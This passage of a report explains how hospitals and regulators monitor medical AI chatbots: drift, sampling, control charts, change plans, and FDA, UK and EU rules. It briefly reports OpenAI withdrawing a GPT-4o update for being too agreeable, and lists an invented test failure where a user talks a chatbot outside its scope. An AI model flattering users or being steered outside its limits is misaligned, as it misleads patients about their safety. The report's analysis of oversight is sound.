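Physicians also dispute whether the review covers the right things. The Utah Medical Board (2026) argued in a letter to the state that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, since a patient may have developed side effects or started another drug. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI must refer complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for one. Researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, see a gap in that safeguard: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Public documents don't show that Doctronic has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. A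 reviewing physician given only the data the AI had would lack the same information, so their agreement with the AI couldn't reveal that anything was missing.

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, nevertheless counts the early reviews among the pilot's meaningful safeguards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Utah's draft law of November 2026 suggests that this protection weakens sharply after the first stage. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider's evaluation of each output before it reaches the patient, which rules out checking only a sample or checking afterwards.

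### When to move forward and when to move back

A hospital could let Example A's chatbot leave full review once it has caught a set number of emergencies and missed no more than a set number, both overall and in each important group. The hospital should also insert known errors to check that its reviewers catch them, because a lack of reported errors may only mean that the nurses have stopped looking.

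Returning to an earlier stage should take less evidence than advancing to the next, because restoring full review unnecessarily wastes some of the nurses' time, but patients may be harmed if the hospital waits for proof of a fault. A single serious error with an unknown cause is enough reason to restore full review while someone investigates. So is a new version of the model or a decision to offer the chatbot to a new group of patients, because the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

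### Drift

Drift is a change in performance after release caused by changes in people, data, practice or the model. In Example A, the hospital might advertise the chatbot to older patients, who describe heart attacks differently. A new virus might make a cough and a fever more dangerous than they were during testing. In Example B, teachers might work out what kind of writing the marking program scores highly and train pupils to write that way.

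The most direct way to detect drift is to compare the chatbot's advice with what later happened to each user, but this information arrives late. Someone whom the chatbot wrongly told to stay at home may reach hospital three days later, and the hospital may take weeks to complete the record. The latest figures will look too good because they leave out some missed emergencies. The hospital can avoid this by waiting a fixed period, say six weeks, before counting each user's result.

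Many hospitals find it easiest to follow up only the people a tool flags, which can hide the most dangerous kind of drift, a fall in sensitivity. With 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, about 16.2% of the chatbot's alarms are correct. If its sensitivity fell to 90%, it would miss twice as many emergencies, but the share of correct alarms would fall only to 15.5%, a change hardly anyone would notice.

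The hospital therefore has to follow up some of the 88,300 users who received less urgent advice. A simple random sample would be inefficient, since only about one in 880 of them had an emergency. The hospital could sample more heavily where a miss is more likely, then scale up each group's count to match its sampling rate. Suppose 8,300 of these users mentioned chest pain, breathlessness, sudden weakness or a severe headache, and the hospital follows up half of them and one in 40 of the rest. If it finds 40 missed emergencies in the first group and one in the second, the estimated total is 40 × 2 + 1 × 40, or 120. This estimate is still rough, because finding one more in the second group would raise it by 40.

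Searching emergency admissions for people who had recently used the chatbot is cheaper. It would find many of the cases the chatbot missed, but not people who went to another hospital or died at home.

#### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the hospital watches in Example A | How quickly it can react | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input monitoring | Users' ages and languages, the symptoms they mention | Days | A change in the model that leaves the inputs the same |
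| Outcome monitoring | Later diagnoses and admissions | Weeks or months | People who never reappear in the records |
| Sampled expert review | Clinicians' judgement of selected conversations | Days or weeks | Rare errors, and facts that the user left out |
| Override rates | How often nurses reject the advice | Immediately | Errors that the nurses also miss |

Input monitoring is fast because nobody has to know whether the advice was right. It's best at showing that something has changed and should be investigated. The share of users whom the chatbot sends to emergency care is just as quick to check. In a normal week, about 225 of 1,920 users would get that advice. A fall to 170 would be very unlikely to happen by chance, but it could mean either that fewer people had emergencies or that the chatbot was missing more of them.

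Expert reviewers can recognise an error without waiting for an outcome. But if a clinician read 200 randomly chosen conversations a week in which people were told their problem was less urgent, they would see a missed emergency only about once a month. Reviewing a mixture of random and suspicious cases is a better use of clinicians' time.

Override rates are the hardest to interpret. If nurses reject 10% of the chatbot's advice in January and 3% in June, the chatbot may have improved or the nurses may have become too trusting. The rates are useful mainly alongside the inserted errors, which show whether nurses are still checking. Override rates cannot be measured if no nurse sees the advice first.

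### How long it takes to notice a doubled miss rate

Suppose the chatbot's miss rate rises from the permitted 5% to 10%. The number of emergencies that the hospital must review to notice depends on how many false alarms and missed changes it will tolerate. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the usual formula is:

*n* = [1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90)]² ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)²

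The hospital would need to review about 150 emergencies. Example A has 2,000 a year, or about 38 a week, so this would take about 4 weeks if the hospital reviewed every emergency and about 39 weeks if it reviewed one in ten, plus any delay in the records. The faulty chatbot would miss about 15 emergencies instead of 8 in 4 weeks, and about 150 instead of 75 in 39 weeks.

The hospital has to identify these emergencies independently of the chatbot's advice. If it reviewed only the emergencies the chatbot flagged, it would never find one the chatbot missed.

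The hospital would set the alarm at 13 misses in 150. A chatbot with a 5% miss rate would set off a false alarm about 4% of the time, and one with a 10% miss rate would set off the alarm about 75% of the time. But a hospital that repeats the review every four weeks does so 13 times a year, which gives it about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm a year even if the miss rate stays at 5%.

#### Control charts

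A control chart plots a result over time and marks the range that chance would normally produce. The traditional limit is three standard deviations from the expected value, which here means an alarm at 16 misses in 150. This cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 5% a year. But each review has only a 43% chance of detecting a doubled miss rate, so detection takes about nine weeks on average instead of five.

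A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart updates a score after every emergency rather than at the end of each review. The score starts at zero and never goes below it. In a chart designed to detect a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 10%, each miss adds ln(0.10 ÷ 0.05), or about 0.69, and each catch subtracts about 0.054, so about 13 catches cancel one miss. The score tends to drift back towards zero at a 5% miss rate and to rise at 10%.

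The hospital investigates when the score passes a limit. If the limit is 3 and the miss rate suddenly jumps to 50%, the score will usually pass the limit after about ten emergencies, or within two days at Example A's rate. The hospital should choose the limit by simulating a chatbot that is working normally and seeing how often its score passes the limit.

### Changes authorised in advance

Developers need to repair faults and adapt to drift, but each repair can introduce new errors. If a regulator had to approve every change, patients might wait months for a fix. A predetermined change control plan avoids this by saying in advance which changes a developer may make and how it will test each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance published in August of that year, sets out three parts:

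- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their effects.

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device. The developer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again for each one.

Suppose the FDA had authorised Example A's chatbot as a device. The plan might allow the developer to retrain it on everyday descriptions of strokes from several hospitals. Before releasing the new version, the developer would have to show on fresh cases that sensitivity was at least 95%, specificity was at least 90% and no named group of users did worse. The impact assessment would consider whether greater sensitivity to strokes might cause false alarms among people with migraines. If the new version failed any test, the old one would stay in use.

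Extending the chatbot to babies would change its intended use, so it would fall outside the plan and the developer would need a new authorisation. The users would be parents instead of patients, the illnesses would differ, and none of the tests on adults would apply. An entry such as "adopt better models as they become available" would also be unsuitable because it is too vague for the FDA to judge the risks or the tests.

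The hospital should ask the developer to compare each new version with the one the FDA authorised as well as the previous one, so that small losses don't add up unnoticed.

### When the supplier changes the model

A change control plan works only if the developer controls the changes. Many medical chatbots use a language model that another company owns and runs on its own servers. If that company updates the model, the chatbot's advice can change while the product's version number stays the same.

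Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou showed how large such changes can be in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether the same numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. These models are long out of date, and the test was not medical, but a developer that relies on carefully worded instructions could face the same problem.

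A supplier's own tests may miss a fault in an update. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too agreeable. OpenAI later said that its standard tests and trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. A symptom checker with the same fault might reassure a man who says his chest pain is probably indigestion.

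#### What a contract can do

The hospital's contract with the developer can require a fixed, dated version of the model and a log of which version produced each answer. It can also require notice before any change and a period when the old and new versions are both available for testing, and it can give the hospital the right to keep or restore the old one. The developer needs matching terms from its supplier, because it can't promise the hospital a version that the supplier is free to replace.

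Suppliers eventually retire even fixed versions of a model, so the notice period has to be long enough for a full retest. If the hospital needs four weeks to test and six weeks for outcomes to arrive, 30 days' notice is too short. The contract should also cover the supplier's safety filters and the sources that the chatbot searches, because changes to either can alter the advice even when the model stays the same.

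Two rules from Utah, one still in draft, could help. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which governs the Nolla pilot, requires any change to the company's methods or safety protocols to be in writing and signed by every party. That rule would clearly cover a change of model if the protocol named the model. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft law would make hospitals record which version of each AI tool they are running.

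#### Repeating the same tests

The hospital can't rely on a contract to learn of changes that the supplier doesn't disclose. To detect them, it can keep a private set of, say, 200 emergencies and 200 other cases and run them through the chatbot every night. These tests could reveal within a day a fault that might take a month to show up in patients' outcomes. They can't detect drift in the patient population, because the test cases stay the same.

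The hospital should compare the results case by case as well as in total. If the old and new models both catch 190 of the 200 emergencies, both have a sensitivity of 95%, but the new model might miss eight that the old one caught. If all eight are strokes, the hospital would overlook a serious fault by checking only the total. Since the same model can give different answers on different nights, the hospital should first run the tests repeatedly on an unchanged version to learn how much variation is normal.

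### Recalls and incident reports

Regulators also learn about faults from recalls and reports of harm. A medical device recall can mean a software correction or removal from the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

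The early recalls are a good reason to monitor a new device most closely in its first year. But many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall, which inflates the share of early ones. Lee and colleagues also found that most of the recalled products had undergone little or no clinical evaluation. This suggests that testing before release prevents recalls but doesn't prove it, since devices with and without such evaluation may differ in other ways.

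Publicly traded companies made just over half the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. One reason may be that investors press them to release products quickly. Another could be that large companies' devices have more users, who find more faults. A device may have no recalls because it is safe or because nobody monitored it closely.

Reports of harm are harder still to interpret. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley et al., 2024) reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI. It found that 108 (25%) might involve the AI, but 148 (34%) didn't contain enough information to tell. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) studied the FDA's main database of such reports and concluded that it was inadequate for assessing AI devices' safety. A handful of products accounted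 for nearly all the reports.

The reporting system works best when a device visibly breaks, as when a pump stops or a battery catches fire. When a chatbot gives wrong advice, the patient may blame the illness, and the doctor who later treats them may not know they used a chatbot. A useful report would include the chatbot's version, the user's messages, the advice and what happened next. The hospital can make reporting easier by having emergency staff ask patients whether they consulted the chatbot, and by storing each conversation under a number that staff can add to an incident report.

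### Triggers for warning, restriction and withdrawal

Monitoring protects patients only if someone acts on the results. Utah can end the Doctronic agreement at any time and for any reason, but the agreement doesn't specify an error rate at which it must. When 11 members of the medical board asked for a halt in March, as Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports, the two sides had no agreed threshold to settle the matter. A hospital can avoid this by writing its triggers down before release:

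| Response | Possible triggers for Example A | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 13 to 15 misses in a review of 150 emergencies, or a sudden change in the share of users sent to emergency care | Investigates within days and reviews more conversations |
| Restriction | 16 or more misses, two warnings in a row, two serious errors with the same cause, or an untested change of model | Restores the previous version, excludes the affected group or has nurses approve all advice |
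| Withdrawal | A serious fault that no restriction can contain, a failed retest, or a developer's refusal to provide logs after a serious injury | Switches the chatbot off and contacts users who may have received the wrong advice |

If the miss rate is still 5%, two successive reviews will both reach 13 misses only about once in 700 pairs, so the second warning justifies a restriction. The triggers based on single events don't need statistics. If two people with strokes describe a drooping face and the chatbot tells both to rest, the hospital has found a fault, even if the overall miss rate is low.

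Withdrawing the chatbot can also harm patients, because even one that misses 10% of emergencies may do better than people deciding for themselves. Before release, the hospital therefore needs to know whether its nurses could take up to 1,900 extra calls a week if the chatbot is withdrawn. It should also name someone who can switch the chatbot off at any hour, and rehearse the shutdown.

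## What medical regulators and professional bodies require

The hospital in Example A chose its own measures, pass marks and triggers. How much of this the law would have required depends on the country and on whether it classes the chatbot as a medical device. The developer of a medical device usually has to satisfy a regulator or another outside body before selling it. If the chatbot isn't classed as one, patients may have little protection beyond the hospital's own checks and the general law on advertising and negligence.

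### How an AI device reaches the American market

The FDA places devices in three classes by risk. Makers of most class I devices, such as elastic bandages, can sell them without a review. Other devices usually take one of three routes:

| Route | Which devices | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly class II (moderate risk), with a similar device already on the market | That the device is "substantially equivalent" to the existing one, sometimes without new clinical data |
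| De Novo classification | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device on the market | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, from tests suited to the new device |
| Premarket approval | Class III (high risk) | The same assurance, normally from clinical studies |

Most of the roughly 1,450 authorised AI devices took the 510(k) route, according to the Congressional Research Service. That route compares a new device with an older one, so a new X-ray tool can reach the market by performing like an existing one, even if nobody has shown that the existing one helps patients. IDx-DR, which detects eye disease, had no predecessor, so it took the De Novo route. Later tools for the same disease could be compared with it.

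At least one authorised device contains a language model. Innolitics describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route in December 2025. Its language model handles the conversation, but a fixed protocol operates underneath and a clinician supervises. Engineers can test a fixed protocol much more thoroughly than a language model, so this clearance is a poor guide to how the FDA would treat Example A's chatbot, which judges urgency itself.

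After authorisation, the manufacturer must run a quality system and report deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused. No general rule requires it to keep measuring the device's sensitivity, although the FDA can require this as a special condition for a particular device.

### Software that the FDA does not review

In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The software has to meet four conditions:

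- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from tests and monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they needn't rely mainly on the software.

None of the four conditions concerns accuracy, so a program could meet them all and still give bad advice a third of the time. The fourth condition relies on professionals to check recommendations when they can, but the radiologists who followed false AI suggestions could see every mammogram themselves.

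The FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions in guidance issued in January 2026. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is enforcement discretion, which the FDA can withdraw without congressional approval.

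Example A's chatbot fails the third condition because it advises patients, so a developer that marketed it for judging the urgency of symptoms would probably need FDA authorisation. But a product's intended use depends largely on what its maker claims for it. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, although people can ask it the same questions they would ask a symptom checker. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, has said that one of its generative AI features needed no premarket submission. Device law usually doesn't cover software that only handles administrative work.

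In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI tools that count as medical devices throughout their life. It recommends that developers report results by subgroup and explain how they will monitor performance. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* explains that a monitoring plan would describe how the manufacturer will collect data, detect changes and correct faults, and that the plan could count as a safeguard in the application for authorisation. The guidance would not be binding even if finalised.

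### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper has even less force. It isn't guidance, and the FDA states that it sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications. The agency also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. Until then, the FDA's decisions on individual devices showed developers what it would accept.

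The FDA normally expects developers to test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. With generative AI, it says, the range of both "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). A patient can type anything, and the same words can produce different answers. The FDA therefore asks how to decide which tools need the most evidence, and how to test a tool when it is only possible to test a small part of what it might do.

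#### The grid of activity and consequence

The FDA suggests placing each function of a tool on a grid. One axis is how independently the function acts, in four steps:

1. It gives information without pointing to an action, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
2. It directs the user towards an action, such as going to an emergency department.
3. It takes an action under a clinician's supervision.
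4. It acts entirely on its own.

The other axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics lists some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, but advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high-risk, even though the tool only supplies information in both cases. If the tool acts without supervision, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

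Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower a tool's risk ranking if the rest of its answer directed the user to act. The FDA would also consider how a conversation develops, since a chat that begins with general information can end with an instruction. Patient-facing tools might rank as riskier because patients may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer, as Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. Example A's chatbot directs patients to act, and a mistake could kill them, so it would rank high for risk.

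Lenz compares the grid with the combination of probability and severity in ISO 14971. As a tool becomes more independent, people have fewer chances to catch its mistakes, so each mistake is more likely to cause harm. But the grid doesn't include how often the tool makes mistakes. An independent tool that errs once in 10,000 cases could harm fewer people than an advisory tool that errs once in 20 and whose users usually follow its advice. The grid can therefore help a regulator decide how much evidence to demand, but not which of two tools is safer.

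The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports a grid but objects to several details. The Chamber, which represents businesses including device makers and AI developers, wants objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could place similar tools in different positions on it. It also worries that sharp boundaries would tempt companies to design around the category instead of the risk. It doesn't want the FDA to presume that a tool is riskier because patients use it. For example, a tool that collects questions for a future appointment is much less dangerous than one that tells a patient to change a dose now.

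That example is sound, but the FDA's grid could already separate the two tools by how strongly each directs the patient to act. The Chamber's request for criteria is harder to answer because, as Covington points out, the FDA doesn't say how positions on the grid correspond to classes I, II and III, or how much evidence each position would require.

#### Testing competence

Medical boards examine a sample of a doctor's knowledge and have her practise under supervision, rather than testing her on every patient she might meet. The FDA is considering a similar "competency-based" approach, which starts with benchmarking, meaning large numbers of tests outside the clinic. The developer would test the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, and a good result for the underlying language model would not be enough.

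The FDA lists ten areas for benchmarking. A developer would choose those relevant to its tool's use and risk. The failures in the last column are invented:

| Group | Area | A failure that the test might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | The chatbot keeps reassuring a user whose chest pain is getting worse |
| Safety | Staying within its scope | A user persuades it to recommend a drug that it isn't meant to discuss |
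| Safety | Expressing uncertainty and deferring to clinicians | It gives outdated advice with complete confidence |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge | It overlooks a dangerous combination of medicines |
| Clinical skill | Gathering information | It settles on indigestion without asking about breathlessness |
| Clinical skill | Calculation and measurement | It accepts an impossible body temperature |
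| Clinical skill | Communication | It uses terms that the user doesn't understand |
| General performance | Robustness | Its advice changes when the user rewords a symptom |
| General performance | Results by subgroup | It misses more emergencies among people with limited English |
| Independent action | Planning and using other software | It fails to book an urgent appointment and doesn't notice |

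Excessive caution would also count as a failure. A chatbot would do badly on the first test if it sent everyone to the emergency department, and on the second if it refused to answer ordinary questions. The Chamber agrees that evaluators should count errors of too much caution as well as too little.

Besides pass marks set in advance, the FDA wants judges who are independent of both the developer and the supplier of the underlying model. The same would apply to a language model used as a judge. Innolitics welcomes AI judges because experts could mark 1,000 reports and leave the other 9,000 to the AI. But if only 1% of reports had a serious error, the experts' sample would contain about ten such reports, too few to test the judge properly.

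The FDA is also open to shared benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare products on the same test. The agency recognises that public tests have weaknesses, so a shared benchmark would need private questions.

The Chamber dislikes the word "competency", which it thinks implies that a tool has general, human-like ability. It would prefer tests of each task the tool is meant to perform. If a doctor answers well on stroke and anaphylaxis, an examiner can usually infer that she will also recognise a severe asthma attack, because she has trained on all three. ChatGPT Health's uneven results show that the same inference is unsafe for a chatbot. The two proposals still overlap, because the Chamber's list of tasks, like the FDA's list, includes gathering information and recognising when to escalate a case.

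#### Clinical confirmation

The FDA accepts that benchmarks may not show how a tool will perform in a clinic, so it proposes a further step called clinical confirmation. It lists five methods, from the least to the most demanding:

1. testing the tool on past inputs from real patients
2. running it on live cases without showing anyone the output
3. having trained actors play patients
4. having clinicians judge its output on real cases
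5. running a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial.

Not every tool would need the fifth method, a prospective study. The Chamber asks for examples of when the second method, a silent trial, would be enough. It might be enough for software that sorts X-rays. A tool like Example A's chatbot needs a prospective study with members of the public, because none of the first four methods necessarily measures what patients do with the advice.

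#### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after it

The paper's most disputed idea is to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) links this to the difficulty of fully evaluating open-ended systems before they go on sale. The manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift. The FDA asks whether AI "supervisory agents" could do some of this monitoring.

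Innolitics correctly argues that a pre-release study tests one version of a tool on one group of people, often months before launch, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. However, monitoring finds these failures only after patients have been exposed to them.

Suppose Example A's chatbot passed a small test that couldn't rule out a 5% miss rate, and outcomes took six weeks to arrive. One hospital would have about 230 emergencies in that time, and the chatbot would miss about 12 of them if its miss rate were 5%, or about two if it were 1%. If 50 such hospitals started using it on the same day, it would miss about 580 emergencies at the higher rate, or 115 at the lower one, before anyone had complete results. More hospitals would provide more data, but outcomes would still take six weeks. The exchange is much easier to defend if the FDA also limits how many patients can use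 the tool at first.

Monitoring after release also depends on duties that the FDA can enforce, and Lenz thinks the ideas for it may require new legal powers. Some manufacturers' groups have resisted broad monitoring rules. When the FDA asked in 2025 how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, AdvaMed, which represents device makers, recommended relying on existing quality rules and opposed "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements", according to MedTech Dive. If the FDA demanded less evidence before release without gaining firm powers afterwards, patients would lose protection at both stages.

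This disagreement predates the discussion paper. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted new pathways. The American Hospital Association (AHA) has told the FDA that the agency's current process leaves gaps in evaluation after deployment. It wants the FDA to adapt its harm-reporting system to account for bias, hallucinations and drift, which the system currently handles poorly.

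By late 2026 the FDA had received more than 500 comments on its paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible for a tool's safety and performance because they consider developers best equipped to evaluate it. Developers are better placed to repeat benchmarks on each new version, but they often can't see whether a patient told to stay at home arrived at hospital by ambulance three days later. Developers made responsible for monitoring won't have the means to do it unless hospitals have a duty to share that information.

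The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, and the Chamber have both called for oversight of generative AI that rises with risk, but they differ over human control. In June 2026 the AMA adopted policies that demand transparency, audits and physician oversight wherever AI affects care or insurance coverage, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). The Chamber would consider whether a qualified person reviews an output, but as one safeguard among several.

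#### Files on the underlying models

The supplier of a tool's language model may not tell the tool's developer how it trained the model. The FDA suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". The model's supplier would give the FDA confidential information, and developers could refer to it in their own applications with the supplier's permission. The file might cover:

- the model's architecture and the sources of its training data
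- known failures in health care, and benchmark results by subgroup
- safeguards, and whether audit logs are available
- a commitment to give notice of updates.

A file would not count as approval of the model, and each developer would still have to show that its finished product was safe and effective. The FDA concedes that suppliers have little incentive to take part. A supplier with millions of other customers might not take the trouble for a few medical developers, though Innolitics thinks good disclosure could help it win medical business. The FDA also asks which contracts and technical controls would let a developer detect a change in the supplier's model.

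The paper treats AI agents as another source of risk. The FDA proposes no separate rules for them, but it asks whether they need extra tests and oversight.

### The United Kingdom

British device law requires manufacturers to hold clinical evidence for their products. An outside body checks medium- and high-risk devices, but the manufacturer of an ordinary class I (low-risk) device can itself declare that the device meets the rules and register it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Since June 2025, manufacturers selling in Great Britain have also had stricter duties to collect safety information after release and to report serious incidents.

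#### NHS clinical safety standards

Health software in England must also meet two NHS standards. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the software. Each requires a hazard log, a safety case and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician.

In Example A, the manufacturer's log might include the chatbot's failure to recognise a stroke. The hospital's log would cover local hazards, such as a link to the nurses' telephone line that stops working at night. The hospital can't simply copy the manufacturer's safety case, because it has to show that the chatbot is safe enough in its own service.

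The standards don't set a minimum sensitivity, and no outside body has to approve the safety case. Two hospitals could both comply while accepting very different miss rates for the same chatbot. A good safety officer would ask for measured results, but a hospital could also base its hazard log mostly on the supplier's assurances.

These NHS standards can apply even when device law doesn't. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the MHRA has confirmed that some "ambient voice" tools, which listen to a consultation and draft notes or letters for a clinician to review, are not medical devices. The MHRA advises users of such tools to consider what they need for safe deployment. The NHS standards are important here because a missing allergy in a drafted letter could still seriously harm a patient.

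#### The National Commission's recommendations

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its advice in September. The MHRA had set up the commission a year earlier as an independent adviser without legal powers. Its main conclusion, HTN reports, is that current rules suit products that do not change and can be assessed once. In related research, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current rules were sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 61% considered the clinical evidence requirements insufficient.

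The commission recommends staged authorisation for new AI models, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates on learner drivers' cars. A tool would first operate under close supervision, at health care providers that had shown they were ready for it. The manufacturer would gather evidence there before seeking full authorisation. This resembles the exchange that the FDA is considering, but it would expose fewer patients to an unproven tool. The MHRA would have to decide how much evidence a tool needed for full authorisation, and Utah's prescribing pilots show that the number of patients is a poor test on its own.

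Other recommendations apply after release. Manufacturers would report performance more regularly and tell the MHRA when it declined. The public could look up a device's safety information in a register, including reports of adverse incidents. To be useful, the register should also give the number of patients who used each device, since ten incidents among 1,000 patients are much more worrying than ten among a million.

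Manufacturers declare many AI products to be class I devices themselves, which leaves regulators with limited knowledge of the products' risks and benefits. The commission thinks some of these products need more than self-registration before anyone uses them. It wants a clearer definition of a device, a classification that reflects clinical risk, and fines for manufacturers that break the law. These changes would make it harder for manufacturers to avoid scrutiny by choosing a low class for their products.

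The commission would divide responsibility between manufacturers, health care providers, professionals and regulators, and it wants contracts to state which safeguards each side will provide. The arrangement is meant to stop frontline staff being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Its emphasis differs from that of the American providers, who demand that developers be accountable. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which carried out research for the commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the necessary scale.

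None of these recommendations is law. The MHRA said in September that the government would respond formally "in due course", but gave no date.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies to AI. Under its Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, or a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. For software in these classes, a notified body, which is an organisation designated by a national authority for this purpose, must check the manufacturer's quality system and technical evidence.

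The manufacturer must evaluate the clinical evidence before sale and keep updating that evaluation afterwards, which requires measuring results. The regulation doesn't set one pass mark for all devices, so the manufacturer has to justify the balance of benefits and risks for the stated use. A general-purpose chatbot may fall outside these rules if its maker doesn't present it as a medical product, as can also happen in the United States.

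The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. Its provider must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Hospitals that use the system must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor its operation.

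Most of these duties don't apply yet. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them:

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are interacting with an AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, so already in force |
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, including emergency patient triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

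Example A's chatbot could fall under both high-risk categories. If it does, its developer should prepare for the earlier date. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. Well after 2028, hospitals could therefore still be using some older tools that are regulated only under device law.

The Act could also change again before then. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. Manufacturers complain that two overlapping laws make them document the same risks twice. But device law is less detailed than the AI Act on some requirements, such as the quality of training data, so removing the overlap could weaken protections.

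### Professional and accrediting bodies

Professional bodies can't usually keep a product off the market, but they can influence what hospitals ask of a supplier. The guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI covers seven areas:

- policies and governance
- privacy and transparency towards patients
- data security
- continuing quality monitoring
- voluntary reporting of safety incidents
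- assessment of risk and bias
- training.

In the guidance, only the monitoring and the assessment of risk and bias call for measurement, and neither has a pass mark. A hospital could follow the rest of the guidance in full without knowing how many emergencies its chatbot misses.

In its June policies, the AMA goes further and demands audits, but these are positions it will argue for, and they don't bind hospitals or developers. Henry notes in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, also wrote a newspaper article about Utah's prescribing pilot, calling for rigorous evaluation of such systems before doctors have to rely on them.

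The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry measures performance more directly, by collecting data on how imaging tools perform at participating hospitals. A hospital can then compare its results with those elsewhere. Participation is voluntary. The approach is easiest in radiology, where a tool's output can be compared with a radiologist's report, and no equivalent report exists when a patient uses a chatbot at home.

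In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists supports the National Commission's recommendations and says that gaps in the current rules have held AI back. Its president, Stephen Harden, particularly welcomed the commission's support for monitoring devices once they are in use. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges praised the commission for balancing strictness with proportionality. The royal colleges shape doctors' training and practice, but their statements about the commission don't require anyone to test a tool. Caroline Corby, who chairs the body that oversees Britain's health professional regulators, said that professionals still need clarity about what is expected of them.

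### Which rules ask for measured results

| Rule or proposal | Legal force | Who must measure what | Which tools or risks escape |
|---|---|---|---|
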